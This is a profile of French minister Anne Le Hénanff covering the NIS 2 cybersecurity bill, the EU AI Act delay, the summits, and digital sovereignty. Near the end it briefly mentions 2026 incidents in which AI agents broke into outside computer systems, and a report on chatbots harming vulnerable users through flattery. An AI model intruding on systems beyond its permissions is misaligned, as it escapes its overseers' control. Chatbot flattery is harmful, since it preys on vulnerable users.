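# Anne Le Hénanff, French minister for AI and digital affairs

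## From deputy for Morbihan to minister, and the cybersecurity bill she worked on in both roles

Anne Le Hénanff, born in Vannes in 1969, has been France's minister delegate for artificial intelligence and digital affairs since 12 October 2025. She belongs to Horizons, the centre-right party of former prime minister Édouard Philippe. She held local office in Vannes, on the south coast of Brittany, before winning the National Assembly seat for the first constituency of Morbihan, the surrounding department, in June 2022. She kept the seat in the early election of 2024. She sat on the Assembly's defence committee from 2022 to 2024 and specialised in cybersecurity.

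Le Hénanff was the third person to hold the digital brief in 2025. Clara Chappaz held it until the autumn, followed by Naïma Moutchou, who held it for one week in Sébastien Lecornu's first government. Le Hénanff took over in his second government and was still minister in November 2026. Public Sénat's *Sécurité, emploi* (2026) covers the hearing on 4 November where she answered senators' questions about AI and the cyber threat. LCP, the parliamentary television channel, quoted her as minister on 17 November in *Cybersécurité* (2026).

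### What a minister delegate can decide

As a minister delegate, Le Hénanff is a junior minister working under Roland Lescure, minister for the economy, finance and industrial, energy and digital sovereignty. She can defend bills in parliament, press for the decrees that put a law into effect, negotiate with her European counterparts and commission studies, but others control most of the money and much of the administration.

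David Amiel, the minister for public action and accounts, is responsible for the state's own digital systems and for what the state buys. This division was clear when he and Le Hénanff testified together under oath on 20 May 2026 to a committee of inquiry on France's digital dependence. In the minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition commune, ouverte à la presse, de M. David Amiel* (2026), Le Hénanff describes the effort to map the private sector's dependence as her own decision and leaves the public sector to "my colleague" (translated). Both ministers signed the government's pact with the French software industry on 10 September 2026, according to numerique.gouv.fr's *Pacte Numérique et IA*. Anne Bouverot, the presidency's AI envoy, answers to the president. The European Commission proposes EU law and enforces it against the largest platforms.

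The minister speaks for the government on cyberattacks but does not command ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency that deals with them, because ANSSI sits within the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security. A deputy pointed out this arrangement when the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee heard from the agency's director, Vincent Strubel. ANSSI protects the state's information systems and advises public bodies. A decree created the agency in July 2009, but its origins go back to a cipher directorate that the French set up in Algiers in 1943.

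A year into Le Hénanff's term, Messéant (2026) asked in *Mais à quoi donc sert un ministre chargé de l'IA* what a minister for AI is for. Le Hénanff had exposed herself to the criticism by asking the chatbot of the French AI company Mistral what "we" had moved forward for France. Its answer began with 600 AI "ambassadors" in 20 regions and 35,000 companies reached by an awareness campaign. Such persuasion is roughly all a junior minister can do without anyone else's signature. Legislation is harder, and the bill she has worked on longest is the cybersecurity bill, which she first worked on as a deputy.

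### Cyber-defence and the SREN law

Her main parliamentary report came out of a "flash mission", a short inquiry that the defence committee set up in March 2023. She ran it with Frédéric Mathieu, a deputy of the radical left, and they presented their conclusions on 17 January 2024. *Rapport d'information sur les défis de la cyberdéfense* (Le Henanff and Mathieu, 2024) begins with the concepts, doctrines and organisations of French cyber-defence. One of their recommendations was to update the strategic review that sets out the country's approach to account for new risks and new participants, including local authorities.

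Le Hénanff (2025) raised the issue again in a written question to the government, noting that President Macron had just requested a new version of the broader national strategic review by May of that year and asking when the cyber-defence review would follow. The broader review appeared in July 2025. By January 2026 she was citing it as a minister, describing it as the government's up-to-date diagnosis of the threat, while a separate national cybersecurity strategy was still in preparation.

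She also worked on the SREN law, the 2024 act on securing and regulating the digital space, in both roles. She was among the deputies who passed it, while Jean-Noël Barrot, then the digital minister, steered it through parliament. The act covers subjects ranging from online content to cloud services, and much of it needed implementing decrees to take effect. As minister, she called publishing those decrees her priority, and by May 2026 she said 84 per cent of the implementing measures were in place.

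The law provides for an anti-scam filter to protect the public against phishing and fraudulent websites. In January 2026 Louise Morel, a centrist deputy, told Le Hénanff that online fraud was costing the French an estimated 5.3 billion euros a year and that the decree for the filter had still not appeared. She replied that the government had decided only in mid-December which police office would run the filter, and that staffing was still undecided. In May she said that the draft decree had gone to the European Commission and that the government aimed to apply it in September 2026.

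### What NIS 2 requires

The resilience bill is larger. It writes three European directives of December 2022 into French law: one on the physical and organisational resilience of critical operators, one on the financial sector's digital systems, and NIS 2, on cybersecurity across the economy. A directive sets a result that governments must achieve through their own laws. The deadline for NIS 2 was 17 October 2024.

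NIS 1, the predecessor of NIS 2, applied to a few hundred organisations in France. NIS 2 covers far more, across 18 sectors. Le Hénanff has put the number at 15,000, both as deputy and as minister. LCP gives a range of 15,000 to 18,000, up from 500, and *Cyberattaques à répétition* (Olivier, 2026) puts the total above 18,000. By the Sénat's count, nearly 1,500 of them are local authorities, which makes the earlier recommendation about local authorities seem more important.

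The bill sorts these organisations into "essential" and "important" entities. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission spéciale* (Bothorel, Bouloux and colleagues, 2025), the committee report that Le Hénanff co-signed, explains their duties article by article. Entities must give ANSSI the information the agency needs to keep a register, and take technical, operational and organisational measures in proportion to their risks. ANSSI publishes requirements for these measures, and an entity that has followed them can rely on this if the agency inspects it. Entities must also notify ANSSI without undue delay when a serious incident affects their services.

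NIS 2 covers food production, which NIS 1 did not, and a food manufacturer with 120 employees counts as an important entity. If ransomware stops its production line, the directive requires the company to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. ANSSI's inspectors may check whether the company had taken proper precautions, and the company pays for the inspection. Obstructing the inspectors is punishable by a fine.

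If the inspectors find a breach, ANSSI can open proceedings and order the company to fix it, but only a separate sanctions commission under the prime minister can impose the main penalties, so ANSSI must refer the case there. NIS 2 requires member states to set the maximum fine for an important entity at no less than the higher of 7 million euros and 1.4 per cent of worldwide turnover. For an essential entity, the maximum must be at least the higher of 10 million euros and 2 per cent.

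Publicity may worry some managers more than the fine. ANSSI could require an organisation to tell the public about an attack, or announce it directly. *Projet de loi NIS 2* (Loupia, 2026) gives the examples of a hospital, a telecoms operator and an electricity supplier. This is probably the bill's most visible change for patients and customers, who at present may learn of a breach late or not at all.

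### Rapporteur for Title II

The government tabled the bill in the Senate on 15 October 2024, too late for France to meet the NIS 2 deadline two days later. The Senate passed the text on 12 March 2025. In the Assembly it went to a special committee. On 8 April the committee appointed Éric Bothorel as general rapporteur and one rapporteur for each of the three titles, according to its minutes (Assemblée nationale, 2025). Le Hénanff became rapporteur for Title II, on NIS 2. A rapporteur studies the text for the committee, hears from those it affects, proposes amendments and advises colleagues on theirs. She held her own hearings between May and July, alongside 14 sessions of the full committee.

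Deputies took up the text on 9 September 2025, just after François Bayrou's government had fallen, with no minister present. In the minutes of the opening debate, the Assemblée nationale's *Discussion générale sur le projet de loi* (2025), Le Hénanff says her work followed two principles, balanced drafting and avoiding gold-plating. She said that gold-plating, which means adding national requirements to those in the directive, was "in nobody's interest" (translated). She also wanted people to stop treating cybersecurity as a technical matter, because she saw it as primarily a question of how an organisation is run.

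Her amendments were mostly attempts to keep the French text close to the European one. She and Bothorel proposed clarifying article 13, which exempts organisations already under equivalent EU rules; the Assemblée nationale's minutes of a later sitting open with this proposal. *Amendement n° CS363* (Le Hénanff, 2025) would have had certain digital providers use the Commission's criteria to judge whether an incident was serious, but the committee rejected it. In *Amendement n° CS383*, which she later withdrew, Le Hénanff (2025) objected that the bill opened data on the ownership of internet domain names only to ANSSI and to officials acting in criminal cases, when the directive also covers other lawful applicants. Here the French text fell short of the directive and she wanted it to go further, which shows that she was seeking fidelity to the directive, not simply as little regulation as possible.

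The committee discussed 472 amendments, adopted 244 and approved the bill unanimously on 10 September. A month later she became minister for digital affairs. She knew the bill very well, and it seemed to face hardly any opposition.

### Fourteen months to reach the floor

The Assembly did not debate the bill in full session until November 2026. Part of the delay happened while she was in office. Bothorel and his co-rapporteurs blame the earlier part on the dissolution of 2024, the fall of Michel Barnier's government and the resulting crowded calendar.

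On 13 January 2026 she appeared before the Assembly's economic affairs committee. Aurélien Lopez-Liguori, of the far-right Rassemblement national, had sat on the special committee with her. He said hackers had broken into France Travail (the state employment agency), the interior ministry and the sports ministry, and asked who would answer for the security holes. He also said France was already two years late with NIS 2 (the actual delay was fifteen months) and that Lescure had failed to give a clear timetable the week before. She replied that writing the directives into law was "an obligation and we will meet it", but added, "I cannot give you a precise date" (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Mme Anne Le Hénanff*, 2026; both quotations translated).

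That was candid, and a minister delegate does not control the parliamentary timetable. The other half of her answer was weaker. She said that the government had learned all the lessons of the attacks, that ANSSI was watching over the state's systems, and that the deputy could be reassured. She did not address his question about responsibility.

In the spring a 15-year-old broke into the site of ANTS, the agency that handles French identity documents and vehicle registrations. This time the criticism came from her own side. In *Cybersécurité*, the official record of his question to the government in early May 2026, Bothorel called the attack "too simple" (translated). He said it was the work of a teenager using alarmingly ordinary methods, not a foreign power. He argued that companies and local councils would not raise their standards while the state failed to secure itself, and that people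 would not prove their age online, as the government wanted for social networks, if they expected the data to leak. He asked for the anti-scam filter and for a debate on the bill before the session ended. He was also worried by an announcement that ANSSI would no longer help to secure the state's information systems, and asked who would do it instead.

Le Hénanff answered with the measures that Lecornu had announced the previous Thursday. The government would create a national authority for digital affairs and AI, and a unit to coordinate ministries in a serious cyber crisis. It would release 200 million euros immediately. Each ministry would devote 5 per cent of its digital budget to cybersecurity in 2027 and 10 per cent by 2030, and fines from the data protection regulator would go towards the state's defences. She said the Assembly "should" examine the bill before the summer. She gave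 no answer on ANSSI.

Bothorel had already said that the 200 million would not be enough. It came from existing funds in France 2030, the state investment plan for innovation. Two weeks later, Le Hénanff told the committee of inquiry that France had to keep preserving the plan. The percentages may matter more in the long run because they bind every ministry each year, but they depended on budgets that parliament had not yet passed. The reorganisation moved quickly. In June, FW.MEDIA's *De la DINUM à ARIANE* (2026) described the transformation of the state's digital directorate into a new body, ARIANE.

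No debate had taken place by summer, and the one the government then planned for 7 October also fell through. Boero (2026), in *La loi NIS2 encore reportée, nouveau camouflet pour la cybersécurité en France*, attributes the delay to a full agenda and a dispute over encryption. The dispute was over article 16 bis, which senators had added against the government's advice. It barred the state from forcing encrypted messaging services to build in a "backdoor", a deliberate weakness through which the authorities could read messages. The argument for such a ban is that criminals and foreign services can find the same weakness, but it also means investigators lose access to conversations that a court might have allowed them to read. Le Hénanff had pointed out in committee in 2025 that NIS 2 did not require the article, though she had also called for the adoption of Title II, which contained it.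 According to LCP's *Loi sur la cybersécurité* (2026), the dispute held up the whole bill for months.

The failure of the revenue half of the 2027 budget helped to unblock the bill. LCP's *Comment le rejet du budget 2027 pourrait débloquer l'examen d'une loi* (2026) explains how its rejection by deputies would open a gap in the timetable. On 10 November, deputies deleted article 16 bis by 69 votes to 37, with one abstention, according to Baba Aissa's *Loi Résilience* (2026). A week later they passed the bill by 464 votes to 64. Le Hénanff called it "a real paradigm shift" (translated) for companies' cybersecurity.

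By then the victims also included the tax administration, the national register of bank accounts, the housing and education ministries and a subsidiary of La Poste, from which attackers had taken the contact details of 22 million people. Hackers had targeted ANSSI too. An earlier law might not have stopped these attacks, since organisations need time to comply and the state did not need a new law to protect its own systems. But Bothorel's point about example holds, because the government was asking thousands of companies and councils to meet a standard that its own ministries were visibly failing to meet.

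At the start of December 2026 the bill was still not law. Deputies and senators have to agree on a common version, and the deletion of the ban on backdoors is an obvious point of friction because the Senate wrote it. The Commission has taken France to the EU's Court of Justice over the delay. Even after final adoption, the duties will take effect gradually. Musset (2026), in *Les députés adoptent de nouvelles règles pour des milliers d'organisations*, gives the end of 2028 as the target for compliance, more than four years after the NIS 2 deadline for France to have its law in place.

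## Rules for AI: the delay of the EU AI Act, the New Delhi summit and the G7

France had missed the NIS 2 deadline. On 18 November 2025, five weeks after taking office, Le Hénanff called for the EU to postpone the deadline for the AI Act, its 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. By the following summer, the EU had given many companies more time than she had requested.

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

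The AI Act sets duties according to how much harm a system's use could cause. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The law bans practices at the top level, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. Most systems are at the bottom, where the law imposes few duties or none. The dispute over the delay was about high-risk systems, which are legal but heavily regulated.

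They come in two classes. Stand-alone systems help with sensitive decisions, such as whom to invite to a job interview, how to mark an exam or whether to grant a loan. The others are safety components in products already subject to EU safety law, such as machines, lifts or surgical robots.

Most of the obligations fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. A company selling software that sorts job applications has to identify and reduce risks, such as discrimination against older applicants. It has to check that its training data represent the people the software will assess. It must write technical documentation, make the software keep automatic logs, tell employers what it can and cannot do, and design it so that a recruiter can overrule it. Before selling the software, the company must assess whether the software meets all the requirements, sign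 a declaration that it does, and enter it in an EU database. Afterwards, the company has to monitor the software and report serious incidents.

The law states these requirements in general terms. Training data must be "sufficiently representative", for instance, but the text gives no way of measuring this. Technical standards were supposed to supply the detail. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has formally recognised, regulators presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. Without such a standard, the provider has to devise its own method, which the regulator may not accept. Some providers of biometric systems would also have to pay an outside body for an assessment that they could otherwise do themselves.

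The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they were running late. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies could still have started on the documentation, logs and risk assessment. The missing standards were therefore a good reason to postpone the rules, but not to weaken them.

### Twelve months more

Le Hénanff requested a one-year delay for high-risk systems at a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, a day before the Commission was due to propose changes to the Act. She told the conference that France and Germany both supported the delay (Brandstätter, 2025, *12-month delay for EU AI Act’s high-risk regime*). *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025) quotes her as saying, "The AI Act now comes with too many uncertainties."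 She said these were slowing innovation in Europe, and that Europe could not risk holding its companies back while the United States and China led the AI race.

The point about uncertainty was strong, given the state of the standards, but the point about the race is more debatable. American and Chinese providers have to meet the same requirements when they sell high-risk systems in the EU, so the Act does not favour them there. It may still hurt European companies more, because many of them start in that market and small companies find the fixed costs of compliance harder to bear. But the request concerned high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models behind chatbots, where the American and Chinese lead is most obvious.

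Karsten Wildberger, the German minister for digital transformation, also supported the delay, but his argument went further than Le Hénanff's. He preferred a "learn-by-mistakes" approach over trying to rule out every risk in advance. "Let's first build the products," he said, and then look very seriously at how they work and whether they are safe. A delay solves Le Hénanff's problem of missing standards once the standards arrive. But if the problem is that the Act regulates products before anyone has seen them fail, its whole treatment of high-risk systems is wrong, and a delay only gives time to change it.

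Critics feared that the delay would lead to deregulation. Members of the European Parliament told Armangau and Genovese that the Commission's plan would increase the risks to consumers and benefit the big American technology companies, which they accused of stalling on the existing rules. Three NGOs wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, that the changes would "go far beyond mere simplification" and deregulate core parts of the AI Act and of EU data protection law. One worry was that a leaked draft let companies judge for themselves whether their systems counted as high-risk.

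### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. Under the part on the AI Act, known as the AI Omnibus, the rules would apply some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other aids were ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the class. On 7 May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, provisionally agreed to use fixed dates instead. The law firm White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026) sets out the result.

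| Class of high-risk system | Original date | With a 12-month delay | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | August 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products | 2 August 2027 | August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

Stand-alone systems gained sixteen months, four more than France and Germany had requested. The fixed dates also addressed Le Hénanff's complaint about uncertainty better than the Commission's original scheme, because companies can plan for a set date more easily than for a pending Commission decision. But if the standards are late again, companies will face the same difficulty at the end of 2027.

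The EU had to adopt the changes before 2 August 2026, or the old dates would have taken effect. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The changes had entered into force by the start of September.

Much of the Act stayed on schedule. The first eight bans had applied since February 2025, and the AI Omnibus added a ninth, on "nudifier" tools and AI-generated child abuse material, from December 2026. Most of the transparency duties, such as telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot, began on 2 August 2026. The duty to watermark AI-generated content was delayed only until 2 December 2026, although the leaked draft had put labelling off until 2027.

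The rules on general-purpose models were not delayed either. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to document them, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, as planned.

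The final text also partly addressed the concern about self-assessment. A provider that considers its system exempt from the high-risk category must still register it in the EU database, so outsiders can at least see that it has claimed the exemption. The law did reduce duties in other respects. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance is not automatically high-risk if its failure would endanger nobody, and machinery has to comply only with its own sector's safety rules.

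### Her welcome and the objections

On 20 May 2026, Le Hénanff told the committee of inquiry on digital dependence that she was delighted with the deal and that French and European companies had been waiting for the delay (minutes in Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 46*, 2026). She linked the delay to the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, which she read as a call to simplify "the superfluous" (translated).

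This case is harder to make than the one in Berlin. The high-risk rules matter to people whose job or loan applications go through these systems, and they now have to wait longer for protection. Data protection and anti-discrimination law cover them in the meantime, but the Commission says in its guide that existing law is insufficient for the problems AI raises, because it is often impossible to find out why a system reached a decision.

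The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the AI Omnibus from the other side, because she thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and would have liked the EU to change it. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) concludes that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time". Her description is largely right whether or not one shares her view of the Act. Apart from the exemptions, companies will face much the same requirements in December 2027 as they would have faced in August 2026. That is a fault if the requirements are excessive, but it is probably the best part of the deal for those who feared deregulation.

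The larger dispute is over a separate part of the Digital Omnibus package, which would amend the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, partly to make it easier to train AI models on personal data. In January 2026 Cyrielle Chatelain, a Green deputy, told Le Hénanff that the package could call the GDPR into question and asked for her position. The minister answered only that it aimed to simplify the rules on AI and data protection so that European companies could compete better with the American giants. In May she added that the government was paying particular attention to the balance between simplification and data protection, but she did not say which changes would upset it.

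The data part was still before EU legislators in November 2026, when a coalition of NGOs, consumer groups, trade unions, researchers and companies asked them not to sacrifice citizens' rights to it. *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel* (2026), published by the French human rights league (LDH), argues that the changes would considerably weaken the protection of personal data and private communications, and that rewriting well-established legal concepts would create more complexity and legal uncertainty. Uncertainty was also Le Hénanff's main objection to the AI Act, so her own reasoning would require her to answer this criticism.

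### Who enforces the Act in France

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but each has to name the authorities that will enforce it. In September 2025, a month before Le Hénanff became minister, the French government proposed to divide enforcement among existing bodies. The DGCCRF, the economy ministry's consumer protection and anti-fraud office, would coordinate them. The data protection regulator, CNIL, would take most of the uses that affect individual rights, including recruitment and biometrics. The banking and insurance supervisor, ACPR, would oversee credit scoring, and the audiovisual and online regulator, Arcom, would handle some kinds of manipulation and synthetic content. ANSSI and a government team of data specialists would provide technical expertise. The plan needed parliament's approval.

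Under this arrangement a bank would answer to a supervisor that already knows it, but several regulators may interpret the same requirement differently, and none of them has AI as its main job. Le Hénanff's influence over them would vary, because the DGCCRF belongs to the ministry she is attached to, while CNIL is independent. When the committee of inquiry asked her about CNIL in May, she replied that it conducts the investigations and imposes the penalties it wants, and that its decisions were not for the government to judge. Her influence over these regulators matters little for general-purpose models, because the Commission enforces those rules itself.

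In early June Isabelle Rauch, a deputy from Le Hénanff's own party, asked the minister a question that listed delays in implementing the AI Act and insufficient resources among the "warning signs" (translated) for French AI. Rauch also said that France could win if it treated demanding rules as a way to compete rather than as an obstacle. The question was otherwise friendly, but this was close to the opposite of what Le Hénanff had argued in Berlin. Le Hénanff's reply addressed neither the delays nor the resources.

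### The New Delhi summit

Le Hénanff had presented international agreement as the answer to the limits of European rules. On 13 January 2026 she told the Assembly's economic affairs committee that digital regulation "can be fully effective only at the international scale" (translated), because companies would otherwise keep finding ways round it. The minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 41* (2026), also record that she wanted governments to use the AI summit in India in February and the French presidency of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, to bring their positions closer and produce concrete results for "responsible" digital technology that serves people. France was particularly interested in the Indian summit because it had hosted the previous one, in Paris in February 2025.

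The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February, was a poor setting for agreeing on rules. The series had begun in Britain as a modest meeting about the safe use of AI. In *India AI summit*, Kapoor (2026) says it had become an "all-purpose jamboree trade fair" in which safety was one subject among many.

In the main French speech, President Macron said that Europe was "not blindly focused on regulation" but was a safe space for innovation and investment, that France would keep shaping the rules with allies such as India, and that protecting children from digital abuse would be a priority of its G7 presidency. Le Hénanff, a minister delegate, had a smaller role. According to Electronics Media's *A Landmark Week for France* (2026), a promotional account in the trade press, she visited the French pavilion and stressed France's commitment to responsible AI governance and international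 cooperation. Bouverot, the president's envoy, and Chappaz, the former digital minister who was now ambassador for digital technology and AI, also attended.

Dozens of countries endorsed the summit's final declaration, which is non-binding. The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, presented a framework for AI governance that covers ethics, accountability, national sovereignty, access and legitimacy. For France the most tangible results were commercial. More than 110 French companies travelled to India, and 29 of them shared the largest foreign pavilion at the exhibition. None of this makes it harder for a company to get round European law, the problem Le Hénanff had described in January.

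### The G7 digital ministers' meeting

She had a much larger role in the G7. On 29 May 2026 she hosted the group's digital ministers at Bercy, the French economy ministry, about two weeks before the leaders' summit in Évian. Rauch asked her question a few days later, and the exchange appears in the Assemblée nationale's official record as *G7 numérique*. Rauch described the French agenda as AI security, the spread of AI through the economy, the protection of minors and the responsibility of large platforms.

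Le Hénanff called the meeting a success and named three results. The ministers had agreed on a common view of open source, software that anyone may use and modify, which she said would make AI more widely available and countries more sovereign. They had also agreed on self-assessment tools to measure how mature AI is and help companies adopt it quickly. "Above all" (translated), they had adopted common principles on protecting minors online, a subject that she said had previously lacked an international dimension.

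The principles on minors are the closest of the three results to the international regulation she had called for, and getting the United States to sign up to anything on the subject has some value. But the principles are not binding, and the other two results are about spreading AI rather than regulating it. The results she named did not include AI security, which was first on Rauch's list, or the environmental sustainability of AI, which she had told deputies in January she had proposed to her G7 counterparts as a subject. She did say her list was incomplete, so the ministers may also have agreed on other things.

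Rauch had asked for concrete commitments to turn this diplomatic role into a lasting advantage. Le Hénanff replied with existing programmes: the awareness campaign for companies, the effort to attract foreign investors in data centres, and France 2030. She added that France intended to keep influencing the group's decisions until its presidency ended in December.

### Her statements on severe risks

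When Le Hénanff talks about the dangers of AI and digital technology, she usually means harm to democracy and to vulnerable people. At a hearing in January, she listed risks to "our values", "our democracies" and the most vulnerable, "in particular, children" (all translated). Nicolas Bonnet, a Green deputy, adapted a line from Rabelais to warn her that AI without conscience is the ruin of the soul. She answered that her policy was centred on people and that France and Europe had the conscience he was asking for. No deputy at the hearing asked whether people could lose control of advanced AI, and she did not bring it up.

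Her best-documented initiative on risk fits this pattern. In February 2026 she asked CIANum, the government's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, to set up a commission on generative AI and vulnerability, according to Le Fil IA's *Nos vulnérabilités face à l’IA générative* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote and no human checked before publication. The commission's report went to the presidency in November. Its contributors included psychiatrists, a neuropsychologist and specialists in law and computing. The report deals with people who hand their thinking over to chatbots, grow attached to them or come to harm through flattery and isolation, and it has a section on AI toys. These are serious harms, especially to minors, but they are different from the danger that a model helps someone carry out a major attack or acts against its users' instructions.

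Le Hénanff has spoken about controlling AI in general terms. RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026) reports an interview on 15 June, just after the US government had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. She said AI was "not the Wild West" (translated) because Europe had put a framework in place to keep it under control. The next day the European Parliament voted to postpone a large part of that framework. Her statement is still consistent with her support for the delay, since the rules for models like Anthropic's were among those that stayed on schedule.

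Deputies tended to put their questions about the most powerful models to Roland Lescure, the minister above her. In the Assemblée nationale's *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*, Patricia Lemoine asked him about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had limited to about forty organisations because it was so good at finding software flaws. In June, in the Assemblée nationale's *Accès à Fable 5*, Lescure called another Anthropic model "extremely dangerous" (translated) because someone might use it against France, or France might lose access to it. In a second answer, the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne* (2026), he described "intelligent regulation" (translated) as a European third way between the Wild West and badly considered rules. Le Hénanff also used the phrase "third way" at the Senate hearing in November, but Public Sénat summarises hers as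 AI that is sustainable, inclusive and sovereign.

Le Hénanff has not publicly repeated Lescure's warning in the same terms. She has also made no widely reported statement on the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, or on whether humans could lose control of AI altogether.

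## Digital sovereignty: European suppliers, trusted cloud and dependence on American AI

Le Hénanff calls digital sovereignty the guiding thread of her work as minister. The term means the ability of a state, or of Europe, to choose, secure and control the digital technology it depends on. On 20 May 2026 she told the committee of inquiry on digital dependence that sovereignty requires France to know what it depends on, in which sectors and for which uses; to support French and European alternatives; and to enforce European rules, both to protect people and to let companies compete on equal terms.

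David Amiel, who testified with her, said that American suppliers receive 80 per cent of what European companies and public bodies spend on software and cloud services (computing and storage rented over the internet). He defined sovereignty as the capacity to make one's own law. According to the Assemblée nationale's minutes, he wanted France to watch for three dangers: a foreign law may reach French data, a supplier may suddenly cut off a service, or a supplier may sharply raise the price for a customer who cannot leave. Amiel added that a supplier can be reassuring on one of these points and less so on another.

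Neither minister promised complete independence. Le Hénanff said that France would either never be sovereign in software and microprocessors or become so only after a very long and costly effort.

### Measuring the dependence

To meet her first requirement, Le Hénanff asked the government's High Commission for Strategy and Planning to set up a digital sovereignty observatory. Its job is to identify and measure dependence sector by sector and assess the strategic risks. In May it was still collecting answers to an online questionnaire, which companies and public services had until 12 June to complete.

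Amiel said that 62 per cent of public cloud purchasing went to sovereign services in 2025, but he did not say what counted as sovereign. He also said that 90 per cent of the state's spending on office software went to non-European suppliers, above all Microsoft. That spending came to 368 million euros, out of a state digital budget of 4.2 billion, excluding agencies.

Amiel also said that French or European publishers received 54 per cent of the software orders that the state and local authorities placed through Ugap, the central public purchasing body. Cyrielle Chatelain, the committee's rapporteur, replied that the consultancy behind the figure had counted VMware, an American software company, as European because its head office was in Ireland.

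Private companies spend far more. Le Hénanff put the digital spending of the CAC 40, France's largest listed companies, at about 47 billion euros. Chatelain asked how the government could redirect some of it, since large companies had told the committee they saw little appeal in changing tools just to reduce a dependence. Le Hénanff answered at length about investment funds, and Chatelain pointed out that the minister had not addressed private purchasing. The observatory can tell a company that it depends on Microsoft, but that doesn't give the company a reason to pay to switch.

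### A definition before a preference

The Franco-German summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, where Le Hénanff also called for the AI Act delay, was mainly about reducing such dependence. France and Germany decided to write a common definition of a "European digital service". Working groups were to make it legally sound and usable in time for the planned 2026 revision of the EU's public purchasing directives.

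Le Hénanff wants the definition as a basis for a European preference, a rule that would favour European suppliers in public purchasing. Public buyers could not apply such a rule without a test for which suppliers are European, and a losing bidder could challenge a vague test in court. She also has a diplomatic reason. She told the committee that the idea came less naturally to Germany than to France, and that all 27 member states needed a common understanding of it. She hoped to present the definition in June at VivaTech, the Paris technology fair, and then to get the preference into the EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act.

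She gave the committee two different lists of criteria. In her opening statement, she gave as examples the location of the head office, of the data and of the staff who operate the service. Later she said France was proposing the location of the head office, the number of employees or contractors in Europe, and the European share of the value added. The second list would do more for European industry, because a company could meet the first by running another company's product from Europe.

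Neither list includes the company's ownership. Chatelain asked whether a service could be sovereign if the capital behind it came from outside Europe, and whether the talks with Germany had made progress on this, but Le Hénanff did not answer.

The case of Sekoia, a French cybersecurity company she had mentioned earlier in the hearing, may explain why. Sekoia needed to raise more than 100 million euros, and its head feared that he would not find the money in Europe, while American investors were interested. Under a strict ownership test, such a company might lose its European status just as it became large enough to compete. Without one, an American group could buy the company and keep the benefit of the preference. The definition will be of limited use until the two governments decide whether to include such a test.

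### Buying rules and the pact with industry

France could meanwhile change what its own administration buys. In a circular dated 5 February 2026, the prime minister told ministries to share an existing tool if possible, otherwise to buy one, and to build their own only as a last resort. Buyers must apply criteria of sovereignty and security, and the state's digital directorate, DINUM, has to approve software purchases above 2 million euros. Le Hénanff had asked in January why the state should produce what the market already offers. The state still makes exceptions for tools it considers strategic, such as its videoconferencing service, Visio, which Amiel wants to make compulsory by 2027.

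Under article 27 of the SREN law, the government has set the fee for transferring data between cloud providers at zero, so that customers can switch more easily. Article 31 protects the state's sensitive data held by cloud providers. In January, the Rassemblement national deputy Lopez-Liguori reminded Le Hénanff that she had waited impatiently for the decree for article 31 when she was a deputy. He said it had to set sovereignty criteria, including on who owns the provider. She replied that the decree was so close that she could have announced it within days. It appeared on 16 April.

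The pact that she and Amiel signed with the software industry on 10 September sets up working groups for three years, according to numerique.gouv.fr. They will start with office suites, software to secure critical infrastructure, and intrusion tests carried out by AI. Companies can join if they have their head office and industrial capacity in France and are not subject to foreign laws that reach data held there. The pact may help the state explain what it needs, but it gives members no privileged access to state contracts, so it does not create the preference that Le Hénanff is seeking.

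### SecNumCloud and the case of S3NS

SecNumCloud is ANSSI's security qualification for cloud services. Le Hénanff told deputies in January that it covers 1,200 items and that fourteen services had obtained it, including some from OVH and Orange. ANSSI examines the technical defences against attack, the risk of improper access, and the law that applies to the data. The legal check matters because American law can compel a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if they are in France.

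The most disputed of the qualified services belongs to S3NS, a company that the French defence and electronics group Thales set up with Google. Its own staff run Google's cloud software in data centres in France, so customers get many of Google's tools without giving Google their data.

Lopez-Liguori said that France was becoming an American "digital colony" (translated). He asked whether it was normal for a Franco-American service to obtain the qualification that gives access to the state's most secure contracts, and what the qualification was then worth. Le Hénanff replied that because Thales owned 95 per cent of S3NS, there was no cause for concern about cybersecurity or sovereignty. According to the Assemblée nationale's minutes, she later called S3NS a "hybrid" service and counted it among the sovereign services she wanted to develop.

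The criteria for a European digital service offer a way to test her answer.

| Criterion | On her lists in May? | Result for S3NS |
|---|---|---|
| Head office in Europe | Both | Passes |
| Data hosted in Europe | First only | Passes |
| Staff in Europe | Both, in different forms | Passes for the staff who operate the service |
| European share of value added | Second only | Depends on how much of the revenue goes to Google |
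| European ownership | Neither | Would pass, since Thales owns 95 per cent |
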